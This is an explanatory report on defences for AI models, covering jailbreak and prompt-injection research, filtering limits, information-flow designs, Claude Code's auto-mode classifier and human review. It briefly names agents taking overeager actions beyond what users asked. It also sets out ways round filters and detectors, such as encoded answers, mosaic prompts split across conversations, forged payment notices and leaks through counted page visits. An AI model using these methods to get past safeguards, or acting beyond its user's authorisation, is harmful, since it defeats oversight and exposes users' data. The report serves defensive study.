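Getting past a filter may also make the answers worse, because the model has to work in encoded text. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent of difficult science questions correctly in plain text, but only 32.3 and 49 per cent under two attacks that used disguised text. Developers can't rely on this drop, though. According to The Cognitive Revolution, one study found a drop of up to 92 per cent, while later work by Anthropic researchers found almost none in newer models.

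### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has found vulnerabilities in every system it has examined. Davies (2025), who heads the institute's team of attackers, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to find them rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released six months apart. That fits the 40-fold increase in expert effort reported in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

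The longer jailbreak times apply only to the areas developers defend most heavily. Davies says one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for help with biological weapons and about 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models aren't necessarily harder to jailbreak, since differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the improvement to developers' effort and investment.

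*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, the institute's most recent published time. The models and tasks may differ from those in the 7-hour result, so the shorter time doesn't mean that defences had weakened. Expert hours may also be becoming a less useful measure, because in February 2026 the institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

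In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported further progress. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model's own refusals, before any classifier runs, therefore fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent. OpenAI also says that Astra gives safer answers to harmful requests while refusing fewer harmless ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from refusing more.

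Outside testers still get past refusals and filters. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance of a single jailbreak attempt succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra in November at 1.4 per cent for chemical weapons and 2.9 per cent for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7 and 6.2 per cent. In a public contest the same month, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3 per cent against the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4 per cent against the least resistant.

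### Theoretical limits on filtering

No filter has yet stopped every attack. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give three mathematical arguments, based on different assumptions, for doubting that any filter ever will.

Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is harmful. Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, though virus scanners have similar trouble in practice. It also doesn't rule out a filter that makes occasional mistakes, or one that blocks every program it can't verify.

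In another argument, Glukhov and colleagues assume that a model can write its answer in any reversible code the user describes, and that a filter must block a coded version of forbidden text if the user can decode it. If the filter forbids some texts, then for any permitted text, there is a code that turns a forbidden text into it. When the filter has no information about which codes the user knows, it has to block the permitted text too, so the only filters that meet the requirement allow everything or nothing.

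The proof is valid, but it assumes that a filter must act on any possibility of harm, however unlikely. A weather report could be a nerve agent recipe in code, but it almost certainly isn't, and a practical filter can go by what is likely. The proof also covers only filters that judge the answer alone. The user has to give the model the code, usually in the conversation, where an exchange classifier can look for it. The classifier can still miss it, because the user can describe the code as a complicated program, and a filter may have to run the program to find out what it does.

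The third argument, about what Glukhov and colleagues call *mosaic prompts*, is harder to answer. Someone who wants ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment for the key, can ask for its parts in separate conversations. Each part may have honest uses, as file encryption does in backup software. Even a filter that judged every answer perfectly would let them all through, because each is harmless by itself.

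This attack works only if the provider doesn't connect the conversations and the user knows, or can learn from the model, how the parts fit together. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend standard computer security measures, such as monitoring users and controlling who has access. A provider could also restrict the model to answers approved in advance, but the model would then lose most of its usefulness. The knowledge the attack requires also provides some protection, since a person who can divide a weapons project into harmless-looking questions and check the answers already has much of the expertise that filters are meant to keep from novices.

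*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball and colleagues, 2025) shows that filters on prompts and filters on answers both face severe computational barriers if, as is standard in cryptography, we assume that certain problems are too hard to solve in any practical amount of time. The encrypted web page that Grok decoded illustrates the basic idea, since a filter that can't decode a message can't tell whether it is harmful.

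Like most results of this kind, Ball and colleagues' result shows that no filter can guarantee safety in every case, but it doesn't estimate how often real attackers would succeed. They conclude that developers can't separate a system's intelligence from its judgment and leave the judgment to external filters. The result concerns black-box filters, which have access only to the model's inputs and outputs. It therefore doesn't rule out Anthropic's probe, which reads the model's internal numbers, but it gives no assurance that the probe will work either.

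### Whether raising the cost is enough

Defenders can reply that an imperfect filter is enough if jailbreaks take a lot of time and effort and the people who keep trying get caught. Similarly, banks accept that a skilled thief could open any safe, and rely on alarms to bring the police before the thief finishes.

Finding a universal jailbreak cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and would probably cost more than $14,000 for the two best-defended models. Dangerous projects also take many steps, and each needs a reliable answer. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting all ten answers for a ten-step project would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. An attacker could improve on that by retrying failed steps, but each retry gives the provider another chance to notice.

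Repeated attempts to get past a filter stand out. Anthropic's filter refuses 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests. If all of those refusals are mistakes and they fall at random, a customer who sends 1,000 harmless requests has about a 0.02 per cent chance of five or more refusals. An attacker who runs an automated search can collect that many in minutes. However, the mistakes don't fall at random, because chemists ask more questions that look like weapons questions. Someone still has to work out whether a flagged account belongs to a chemist or an attacker.

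OpenAI already uses account history in this way. GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of hacking requests from accounts the company considers higher-risk, and the company's monitoring now covers more context for those users. Using account history is also the most direct defence against mosaic prompts, unless the attacker spreads the questions over several accounts or companies.

Cost is a weaker deterrent for a state or a well-funded group, which can easily pay $14,000 and spare seven hours. The first person to find a jailbreak also bears most of the expense and work, since others can copy it for nothing until the developer blocks it. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded in 98 to 100 per cent of attempts on that model. OpenAI, by contrast, retests new models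 against the jailbreaks it has already found.

The industry is also trying to work out which jailbreaks to fix first. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to rate each jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. An easy jailbreak that unlocks one rude joke would then rank far below a difficult one that unlocks a whole field of weapons research.

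The most serious objection is that attackers can choose which model to use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so the security of the whole field depends heavily on its weakest capable model. Raising the price of a jailbreak on Claude from $14,000 to $100,000 does little to stop an attacker who can get equally good help from Grok for $58. The higher price helps only where the better-defended model offers something the others can't.

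Detection is also weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. No company counts the refusals there, and no classifier runs unless the user installs one. Davies found these models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

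## Automatic guardrails against injection and leakage

Guardrails against injection have to use clues such as where a piece of text came from, whether it contains instructions, and where the assistant is about to send something. A filter that recognises dangerous content, such as nerve agent recipes, won't catch an email that asks for the payroll file, because nothing in the email is dangerous to read. Some guardrails act before or while the model reads the attacker's email, and others limit what the assistant can do afterwards.

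### Marking untrusted text

The simplest defences change only the prompt. In *spotlighting*, the software wraps every tool result in markers, and the system prompt includes a rule against following instructions between them. *Prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Neither guarantees that the model will ignore injected instructions, because the markers and the repeated request are just more tokens in the context window.

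*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested both defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out everyday tasks while an attacker plants text in its tool results. The benchmark's own attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time. A program that rewrote the attack after each attempt, building on the versions that came closest to working, succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both defences. One common trick was to present the malicious action as a step that the user's task required. Repeating the user's request does not protect against this, because the action appears to serve the request.

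Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, measured how spotlighting affects task completion by giving five models 57 AgentDojo tasks with no attack present. Two models completed at least as many tasks with spotlighting as without it, while the completion rate of the worst affected, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 89 to 75 per cent.

### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Developers can also train a model on documents that contain planted instructions, rewarding it for carrying on with the user's task. This needs no extra software once the model is in use, but it only makes the model less likely to obey the planted instructions. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way. Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate to 96 per cent.

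In *Know Thy Enemy*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to list every instruction in the context window, decide whether each one conflicts with the system prompt, and only then answer. On average, the models resisted 92.5 per cent of attempts to change their behaviour, 98.0 per cent of attempts to extract private information and 90.9 per cent of attempts to obtain harmful content. Ordinary answers were as good as before, but writing out the analysis first takes time and computing power. The attacks came from seven established methods, and nobody adapted them to the new training, so these results are no stronger evidence than Meta SecAlign's 2 per cent.

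The best commercial models do much better, but they still fail against a determined attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in 100 scenarios, with the Gemini models' external defences switched off. The attacker's goal was always a single action unrelated to the user's task, such as recording a blood pressure reading for someone who had asked to book a tutor. The action was usually harmless, so a model couldn't protect itself just by recognising danger. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust and withstood the strongest attacker in 66 scenarios, compared with 10 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1 for the open-weight model Kimi K3.

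That strongest attacker itself ran on Gemini 4 Argon. It still broke Argon in 13 of the 100 scenarios, with at most 150 attempts at each, while older Gemini models in the attacker's role hardly ever succeeded. A model's resistance can therefore fall after release, without any change to the model, because better attacking models have come out.

### Injection detectors

A detector is a classifier that checks each tool result for injected instructions before the agent reads it. An operator can add one without changing the agent's model. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the software split each result into sentences and deleted the ones the detector flagged.

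One detector, PIGuard, stopped all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on all five models. Ma and colleagues then had an attacking model revise each attack over six rounds, telling it only how often each version had worked. In one task, the user asks a banking agent to pay a bill. The fixed attack adds a message addressed to the AI, and PIGuard deletes it. The revised attack is a bill with the attacker's account number and a notice that the payment details have changed. Nothing in it reads like an order to an AI, so PIGuard lets it through and the agent pays. The email assistant faces the same problem with the forged notice of a supplier's new bank account.

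The risk is greatest when users let a document decide what the agent does. Against a GPT-4o mini agent with the PIGuard detector, the revised attacks succeeded in 17 per cent of cases where the user had specified the action and all its details, and in 54 per cent of cases where the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. There were only 24 cases of the second kind, but the pattern was the same with two other detectors.

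Detectors also delete harmless text that the agent needs. With no attack present, PIGuard cut the number of completed tasks by a third to a half, depending on the model.

Nasr and colleagues used a stronger attacker, which could see the detector's confidence score. The attacker succeeded 71 per cent of the time against PIGuard and more than 90 per cent of the time against three other detectors, including Google's Model Armor. The researchers still consider detectors useful because these tools are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

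### Why a fixed test set overstates protection

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against injections or jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

The two kinds of test measure different things. If *p*(*x*) is the chance that attack text *x* succeeds, a fixed test with *n* texts reports the average,

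(*p*(*x*₁) + *p*(*x*₂) + … + *p*(*x*ₙ)) / *n*,

while an attacker looks for the text with the highest *p*(*x*), whether or not it is on the list. Suppose a defence always stops 99 of the 100 texts in a test and never stops the last one. It scores 1 per cent, yet anyone who finds the last text will succeed every time.

Developers make the problem worse when they build a defence using the same kinds of attack they later test it on. An attacker can also study the defence. For example, the MELON defence runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from planted text. Nasr and colleagues' program beat MELON 76 per cent of the time without any information about how it worked. When given the full design, the program found attacks that took effect only in the first run, and it succeeded 95 per cent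 of the time.

Even tests that use attacks devised by people go out of date. Kurakin and colleagues note that attacks reused from Gray Swan's public competition succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models, although their own attacker could still break models in the same family.

Adaptive tests can make a defence look worse than it would be in practice. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power who could read a detector's confidence scores, which few criminals can do. Their results are good evidence that these defences can be broken, but not of how often they will be. Ma and colleagues tested an attacker with fewer resources, closer to what a criminal would have, and it beat PIGuard between 1 and 28 per cent of the time, depending on the agent's model.

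### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Another approach accepts that a model may obey the attacker's email and makes sure that the model reading it can't choose what happens next. Willison proposed the basic design in 2023, with one model to plan and another to read untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues developed it into a system called CaMeL in 2025. With CaMeL, the email assistant would work like this:

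1. A *privileged model* reads only the employee's request and writes a short program. The program fetches the unread mail, finds the invoice number in each message, looks up the invoice and replies to the sender.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and fetches the mail.
3. To find an invoice number, the interpreter gives the email to a *quarantined model*, which has no tools. It stores the answer as a value, with a label recording where it came from.
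4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the company's rules. One rule might be that private data can go only to people entitled to read it.

The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it can only alter a stored value there. The assistant might look up the wrong invoice, but the program contains no search for the payroll file, and the email can't add one.

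In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this guarantee *control-flow integrity*. The agent can make only the tool calls in a plan based on trusted text, although an email may still affect which branch of the plan runs. This is the closest equivalent so far to the parameterised query that protects databases. But it doesn't ensure that the values in those calls are true, so if the plan includes paying a supplier, a forged account number can still end up in the payment unless a rule requires account numbers to come from the company's own records.

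Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL trusts the user's message. So it would offer little protection against CoSnitch, where a link submits the attacker's request as if the user had typed it. Information can also leak indirectly. For example, if a program opens a web page once for every unit of a secret number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. Running two models also makes the assistant slower and more expensive.

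The guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one agent fetched job applicants' details from a database, and a coordinating agent included a summary of them in a request for a third agent to post on Slack. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so it trusted an instruction planted in the database and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

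The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. Attacks on their benchmark succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with separate channels. So the weakness was real, but the benchmark's attacks seldom exploited it.

*Information-flow control* applies labels more generally. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels every piece of data for confidentiality and for integrity, meaning how far the system can trust it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* describes these labels as a lattice, an ordering that lets software work out the label of any combination. Combined data is as secret as its most secret part and only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy part. A reply based on both a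 stranger's email and the payroll file is therefore secret and untrusted, and a rule can stop it from leaving the company.

With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo, but some attacks got through when the rules were switched off. Hiding and revealing data reduced the number of tasks completed by 6.3 per cent compared with a basic agent.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that it is still unknown whether systems like CaMeL can withstand a strong attacker who knows their rules. Ma and colleagues' results are encouraging, since fixed and revised attacks both succeeded against CaMeL at most 1.8 per cent of the time on every model. But their attacker had only six rounds and didn't know which defence it faced.

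### Least privilege

*Least privilege* means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Restricting the email assistant to the invoice folder sets a fixed limit, while a system called Progent sets new limits for each request. A model reads the request and writes a policy for which tool calls to allow, and ordinary code blocks all other calls, whatever the wording of the input. But permitted calls can still do harm, and the model may make mistakes when it writes or updates the policy.

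Ma and colleagues tested these defences on a GPT-4o mini agent. The last column comes from AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks.

| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Revised attacks that succeeded | Open-ended tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% | 36.7% |
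| PIGuard (detector) | 43.9% | 0% | 28.0% | 25.0% |
| Progent (least privilege) | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| ROPE (information flow) | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 43.3% |

The revised attacks did worse than the fixed ones against agents with little or no defence, because direct orders already work well on those agents. A real attacker would use whichever kind worked better.

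CaMeL gave the best protection but reduced task completion the most, with the agent completing well under half as many tasks as it did without a defense. Ma and colleagues didn't test it on AgentDyn because it would have needed extensive rules for each group of tasks. They cite an earlier study in which CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks. Its attack success rate there was also zero, as it would be for any agent that took no actions. Progent reduced task completion only slightly on AgentDojo but was almost useless on AgentDyn, probably because it is hard to list the permitted calls in advance when the task depends on what an email says.

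ROPE blocks a tool call if a sensitive detail, such as an account number, comes from untrusted text rather than the user. It has the best balance in the table, but four of the six *AutoDojo* researchers also helped build ROPE.

### Checks on outgoing data

The last chance to stop a leak is just before the data leaves the system. In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested defences against leaks in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, including a database access ID, in a chatbot's system prompt and compared nine configurations, from no defence to every defence combined. An attacking model sent ten messages per round and learned from the replies. The chatbot and the attacking model both used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

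Written rules against revealing secrets held for 49 rounds before the chatbot gave away nearly everything. Screening the user's messages failed after 39 rounds, putting markers around them after 84, ranking instructions after 247, and placing security rules at both ends of the prompt after 277. This last defense had looked almost perfect after 25 rounds, when the chatbot had leaked only a fragment of its instructions.

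An output filter, ordinary code that blocks any answer containing text from the system prompt, was the only defence that worked on its own. It prevented every leak in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. Combining all the defences worked equally well, but the same combination without the filter leaked 23 times in 5,000 attacks, though none of those leaks included a secret.

The filter's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the filter blocked the same kind of text that the researchers counted as leaks. They counted a leak only if an answer contained a secret, the chatbot's name or at least seven consecutive words of the prompt. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a secret in code or spelled out letter by letter would have passed the filter and gone uncounted. The lead researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells AI testing, and the paper recommends its product.

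The test does support a narrower guarantee that a text-matching program will block exact copies of a string it has been set to block, whatever the prompt. This helps protect passwords and keys, which are useless to a thief if they are slightly wrong, although the thief can still ask for them in encoded form. The test also included only attacks, so it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate.

### Claude Code's auto mode

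Some products combine several of these defences. One of the best documented is the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command or file change. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), users approved 93 per cent of these requests, and the constant requests caused approval fatigue. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with automatic checks.

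Harmless actions, such as reading and searching files, run without a check. Edits inside the project folder also run without one, since the user can undo them. A classifier checks everything else, including system commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or anything the agent wrote to explain itself. An instruction planted in a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a hijacked agent can't use its explanations to persuade it. If a file tells the agent to upload the project's passwords to an outside server, the classifier can still tell from the upload and the user's messages that the user didn't ask for this. However, it can't check where the agent found a detail. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell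 whether the agent looked the job up or made it up.

The check has two stages, like Anthropic's newer content filter. The first stage quickly decides whether to allow or block an action and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, the second stage reads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding.

A separate detector scans tool results before the agent reads them. If it finds a likely injection, it adds a warning and leaves the text in place, so the agent still has the information it needs if the alarm is false. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops and asks the user.

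Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 of its employees' real tool calls. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| | False alarms | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, exfiltration attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

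For every 10,000 harmless actions, the second stage prevents about 810 unnecessary blocks, but it also lets through 39 more of every 1,000 exfiltration attempts. A company with very sensitive data might prefer the first stage alone, but that would block one harmless action in twelve and make the agent tiresome to use.

The 17 per cent is about nine actions out of 52, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly labelled the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change made the classifier worse overall.

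### The tests of August 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports two outside tests, which Anthropic commissioned and published. In a two-week pilot, the safety organisation Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. It showed some of the successful attacks to Anthropic, which gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public or private. Apollo Research then repeated the test with attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

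The 7 per cent figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, so the result on unseen attacks is better evidence of a general improvement. Apollo Research designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points, so neither figure is an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

The second test, by Trajectory Labs, covered 72 indirect injection scenarios, each run ten times per model. It compared Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has a similar automatic check called Auto-review.

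| Product and model | Success rate without the automatic check | Success rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Claude Code clearly did better in this test, but mostly because its models resisted almost every attack even without auto mode. The test could therefore hardly measure what auto mode adds. OpenAI's check faced many more attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and it stopped about 70 per cent of them.

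The attacks came from a search against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model that was not part of the comparison. This could have favoured either company, because attacks tuned to one Claude model may work better on its successors than on GPT-5.6 Sol, but Anthropic may also have fixed the weaknesses they relied on. More importantly, nobody adapted the attacks to the models or checks under test, and fixed test sets tend to overstate protection. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample, finding no successes would be compatible with about 4 per cent of similar scenarios being vulnerable. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

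Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. Anthropic justified the change partly by citing a study in which auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. The same kind of check will then also protect people who don't write software and may be less able to tell when an agent has done something wrong.

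### The risk that remains

On 26 August, less than two weeks after auto mode became the default, the security blog Embrace The Red published a successful attack on it. According to Convective's *Is Claude Code Auto Mode Safe?*, the user only asked Claude Code to summarise a website, and this let the attacker run code on the user's computer.

A low miss rate still allows some serious failures when agents do a lot of work. If a company's agents attempt one dangerous action a week and the classifier misses 17 per cent of them, about nine a year will take effect, and some may be irreversible.

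Stricter rules would stop more of these actions, but the designs with the strongest guarantees also prevent agents from doing much of the work people want. Anthropic therefore still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their business runs on. The classifier's most common mistake was misjudging what the user had agreed to, which a user reviewing the change would know.

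## Where human review is placed and which rules call for it

Whether human review helps depends on who reviews and at what point. Anthropic advises users to personally review high-stakes changes, which assumes that the user is not the attacker. A user who checks an agent's outgoing email can stop a stranger's attack, but someone who has typed a jailbreak wants the forbidden answer, so asking that person to approve it achieves nothing.

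### The argument for review

A person should decide whether to release an output that could do serious and permanent harm. Automatic checks miss some dangerous outputs, and some of the resulting harm is permanent. A reviewer can stop an output before it takes effect, and may know things that neither the model nor the checks have access to. An organisation that acts through an AI system should also have somebody who answers for its actions.

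There is good evidence for the first two premises. Claude Code's classifier missed 17 per cent of real overeager actions. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that Operator, a browser agent, made 13 mistakes in 100 typical tasks when tested without safeguards. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five, which included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date, were harder to reverse or potentially serious. Only mistakes like these five need a reviewer beforehand, because someone can correct the others later.

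Whether a reviewer has useful extra knowledge is also an empirical question, and the answer differs between reviewers. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that users' requests are too imprecise to settle what an agent may do. "Fix this bug" doesn't specify which files the agent may change, and a request to follow a file's instructions may authorise whatever an attacker has written there. A more capable model can't supply the missing information, because only the user has it. They cite research in which agents that could question the user succeeded up to 74 per cent more often than agents that couldn't. That result measures task success, not how well users spotted attacks. It also supports review by the user more than review by a stranger, since an accounts employee knows whether she asked for the payroll file and a contractor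 who checks outputs for dozens of companies doesn't.

Wang and colleagues add that an injection can fool both the agent and a model acting as judge. Planted text can fool people too, but an attacker who must get past both a model and a person needs text that works on both.

The premise that someone should be accountable is moral and legal, so no error rate could refute it. But naming a reviewer may not achieve this in practice, because an employee with two seconds for each approval may be blamed for decisions she had no real chance to make.

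The argument also needs evidence that reviewers catch a good share of what the checks miss. If the checks miss a share *a* of dangerous actions, and the reviewer misses a share *b* of those, then a share *a* × *b* gets through. With *a* at 17 per cent, a reviewer who misses half cuts the total to 8.5 per cent, while one who misses nine in ten cuts it only to 15.3 per cent. Testing reviewers on obviously dangerous actions would underestimate *b*, because the actions that get past a classifier often look authorised.

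### Five points at which a person can review

| Point of review | Usual reviewer | What the reviewer can still prevent | Attacks the reviewer can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system releases an answer | Operator's staff | Any harm from the answer | Jailbreaks, and extraction of prompts or documents |
| Before an action runs | User or operator's staff | That action and what would follow from it | Injections by outsiders, and misuse by the user if someone else reviews |
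| Before the agent starts on a plan | User | Every step | Injections that add steps, if software enforces the plan |
| While the agent works | User | Whatever hasn't happened yet | Injections whose effects are visible and slow |
| After an answer or action | Staff of the operator or model provider | Repeat attempts and further damage | Jailbreaks and probing spread over many conversations |

Holding answers for review works where the recipient can wait, as with a letter to a customer. It is impractical for most chatbots because users expect to see each word as the model produces it. The hold also has to come before any software renders the answer. In EchoLeak, the data left when the app loaded an image, so a review window that loaded images would send the data to the attacker while the reviewer was still reading.

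Approval of single actions comes too late for anything the agent has already done. By the time the accounts employee sees a request to approve mailing the payroll file, the file is already in the agent's context window. If the agent has web access and web requests don't need approval, it could already have leaked the salaries by opening a page. The company therefore has to require approval for every route by which data can leave the system.

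The right reviewer also depends on the attacker. If a departing employee asks the assistant to send the customer list to her private address, asking her to confirm will not stop her. Her manager could, but would then have to approve honest employees' messages too, or at least those with attachments.

An employee who approves the assistant's whole plan makes one decision instead of dozens. But the assistant writes the plan before it reads the attacker's email, so she approves a harmless plan before the injection arrives. Her approval protects her only if software then blocks any step outside the plan, as CaMeL does, or asks her to approve it. Even then, a forged account number can get through.

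Live supervision requires a person who can follow the agent's actions as they happen. An agent can send a file faster than a person can read the file's name, and some of its tool calls may never appear on the user's screen.

A reviewer who checks an output after it is sent can't take back a leaked file or harmful instructions that someone has already read. Staff can still close the account, change a stolen password or get the developer to block the jailbreak. They can also compare many conversations and may notice a dangerous project split into harmless-looking questions.

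### Confirmations in current products

OpenAI sorted Operator's tasks and actions by how much harm a mistake could cause and how easily someone could reverse it. The result was three tiers of control:

- Operator asks the user to confirm before it finalises an action with outside effects, such as a purchase or an email.
- On sensitive sites, such as email services, it works in *watch mode*, which pauses the agent if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page.
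- It refuses the riskiest tasks altogether, including bank transfers and share trading.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, Operator hands control to users when they need to enter passwords or card details, and takes no screenshots while they type.

In a test with 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92 per cent of the cases that required it. A later version reached 94 per cent, and OpenAI reports that it asked before every financial transaction in the test. The company credits confirmations with cutting the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90 per cent. But Operator's system card gives no figure for how often users noticed that something was wrong when asked to confirm.

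An injection might stop the model from asking the user, so Operator also has a separate monitor that pauses the agent when the screen seems to contain an injection and lets the user decide whether to continue. In OpenAI's tests, the monitor caught 76 of 77 injection attempts and flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300.

One of the card's examples shows both the value and a weakness of confirmations. A user asked Operator only to check their email. One message told the agent to fill in a survey, and Operator asked whether to go ahead with a survey "that you requested me to complete". The user would know they had made no such request in the conversation, but a reviewer without that knowledge would have to rely only on the agent's account, which came from the email.

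With Amazon's tools for building agents, the application's developer, not the model, decides which actions need approval. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* describes two forms of human review, using the example of an assistant that handles leave requests. In *user confirmation*, the application shows the employee the proposed action, and she accepts or rejects it. Booking leave needs this approval, but checking her remaining leave does not. In *return of control*, the agent prepares the request and returns it to the application, where the employee can correct mistakes, such as a holiday that starts on a Sunday, before the application carries it out.

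With return of control, the request needs another check after the person has reviewed it. In Amazon's example, the agent confirms that an employee has enough leave for three days, and she then changes the three to 100. The agent's check no longer applies, so the application itself has to reject the request. The employee's approval can't replace a rule about what she may do, because she stands to gain from the request.

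Amazon recommends user confirmation to guard against attacks as well as mistakes. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* presents it as a safeguard against malicious prompt injections, since content an agent reads from an outside source may be harmful. AWS describes a separate application for approval by someone other than the user. The reviewer decides in that application, which holds the credentials needed to signal the waiting process to continue or stop.

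*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) uses the term *approval gate* for the general arrangement in which software first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then lets low-risk actions run and sends the rest to a person.

### What 21 products do

Wang and colleagues surveyed 59 papers and the public documentation of 21 agent products as of April 2026. They sorted the security measures into five categories:

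| Measure | Papers | Products |
|---|---|---|
| The user sets boundaries, such as which folders the agent may open | 4 | 16 |
| The user approves single actions as they come up | 5 | 15 |
| The user or operator writes rules | 13 | 14 |
| The user labels data by how far to trust it | 8 | 0 |
| A model checks each action against the user's request | 5 | 0 |

The researchers infer from this that companies have found human participation more reliable than any automatic alternative. They also say the two measures with no products are the ones academics study most, although written rules are well ahead in their own counts.

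The inference is weak. Boundaries and rules run automatically once someone has set them, so only the second row covers human review of particular actions, and six products have no documented form of it. Companies may also like confirmation windows because they are cheap to build and shift responsibility to the user. The zero in the last row is also hard to reconcile with Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic had described in March. In auto mode, a model compares risky actions with the user's messages and lets most of them run without human approval. Anthropic made it the default on several plans in August, so at least one major company has since moved away from routine approval.

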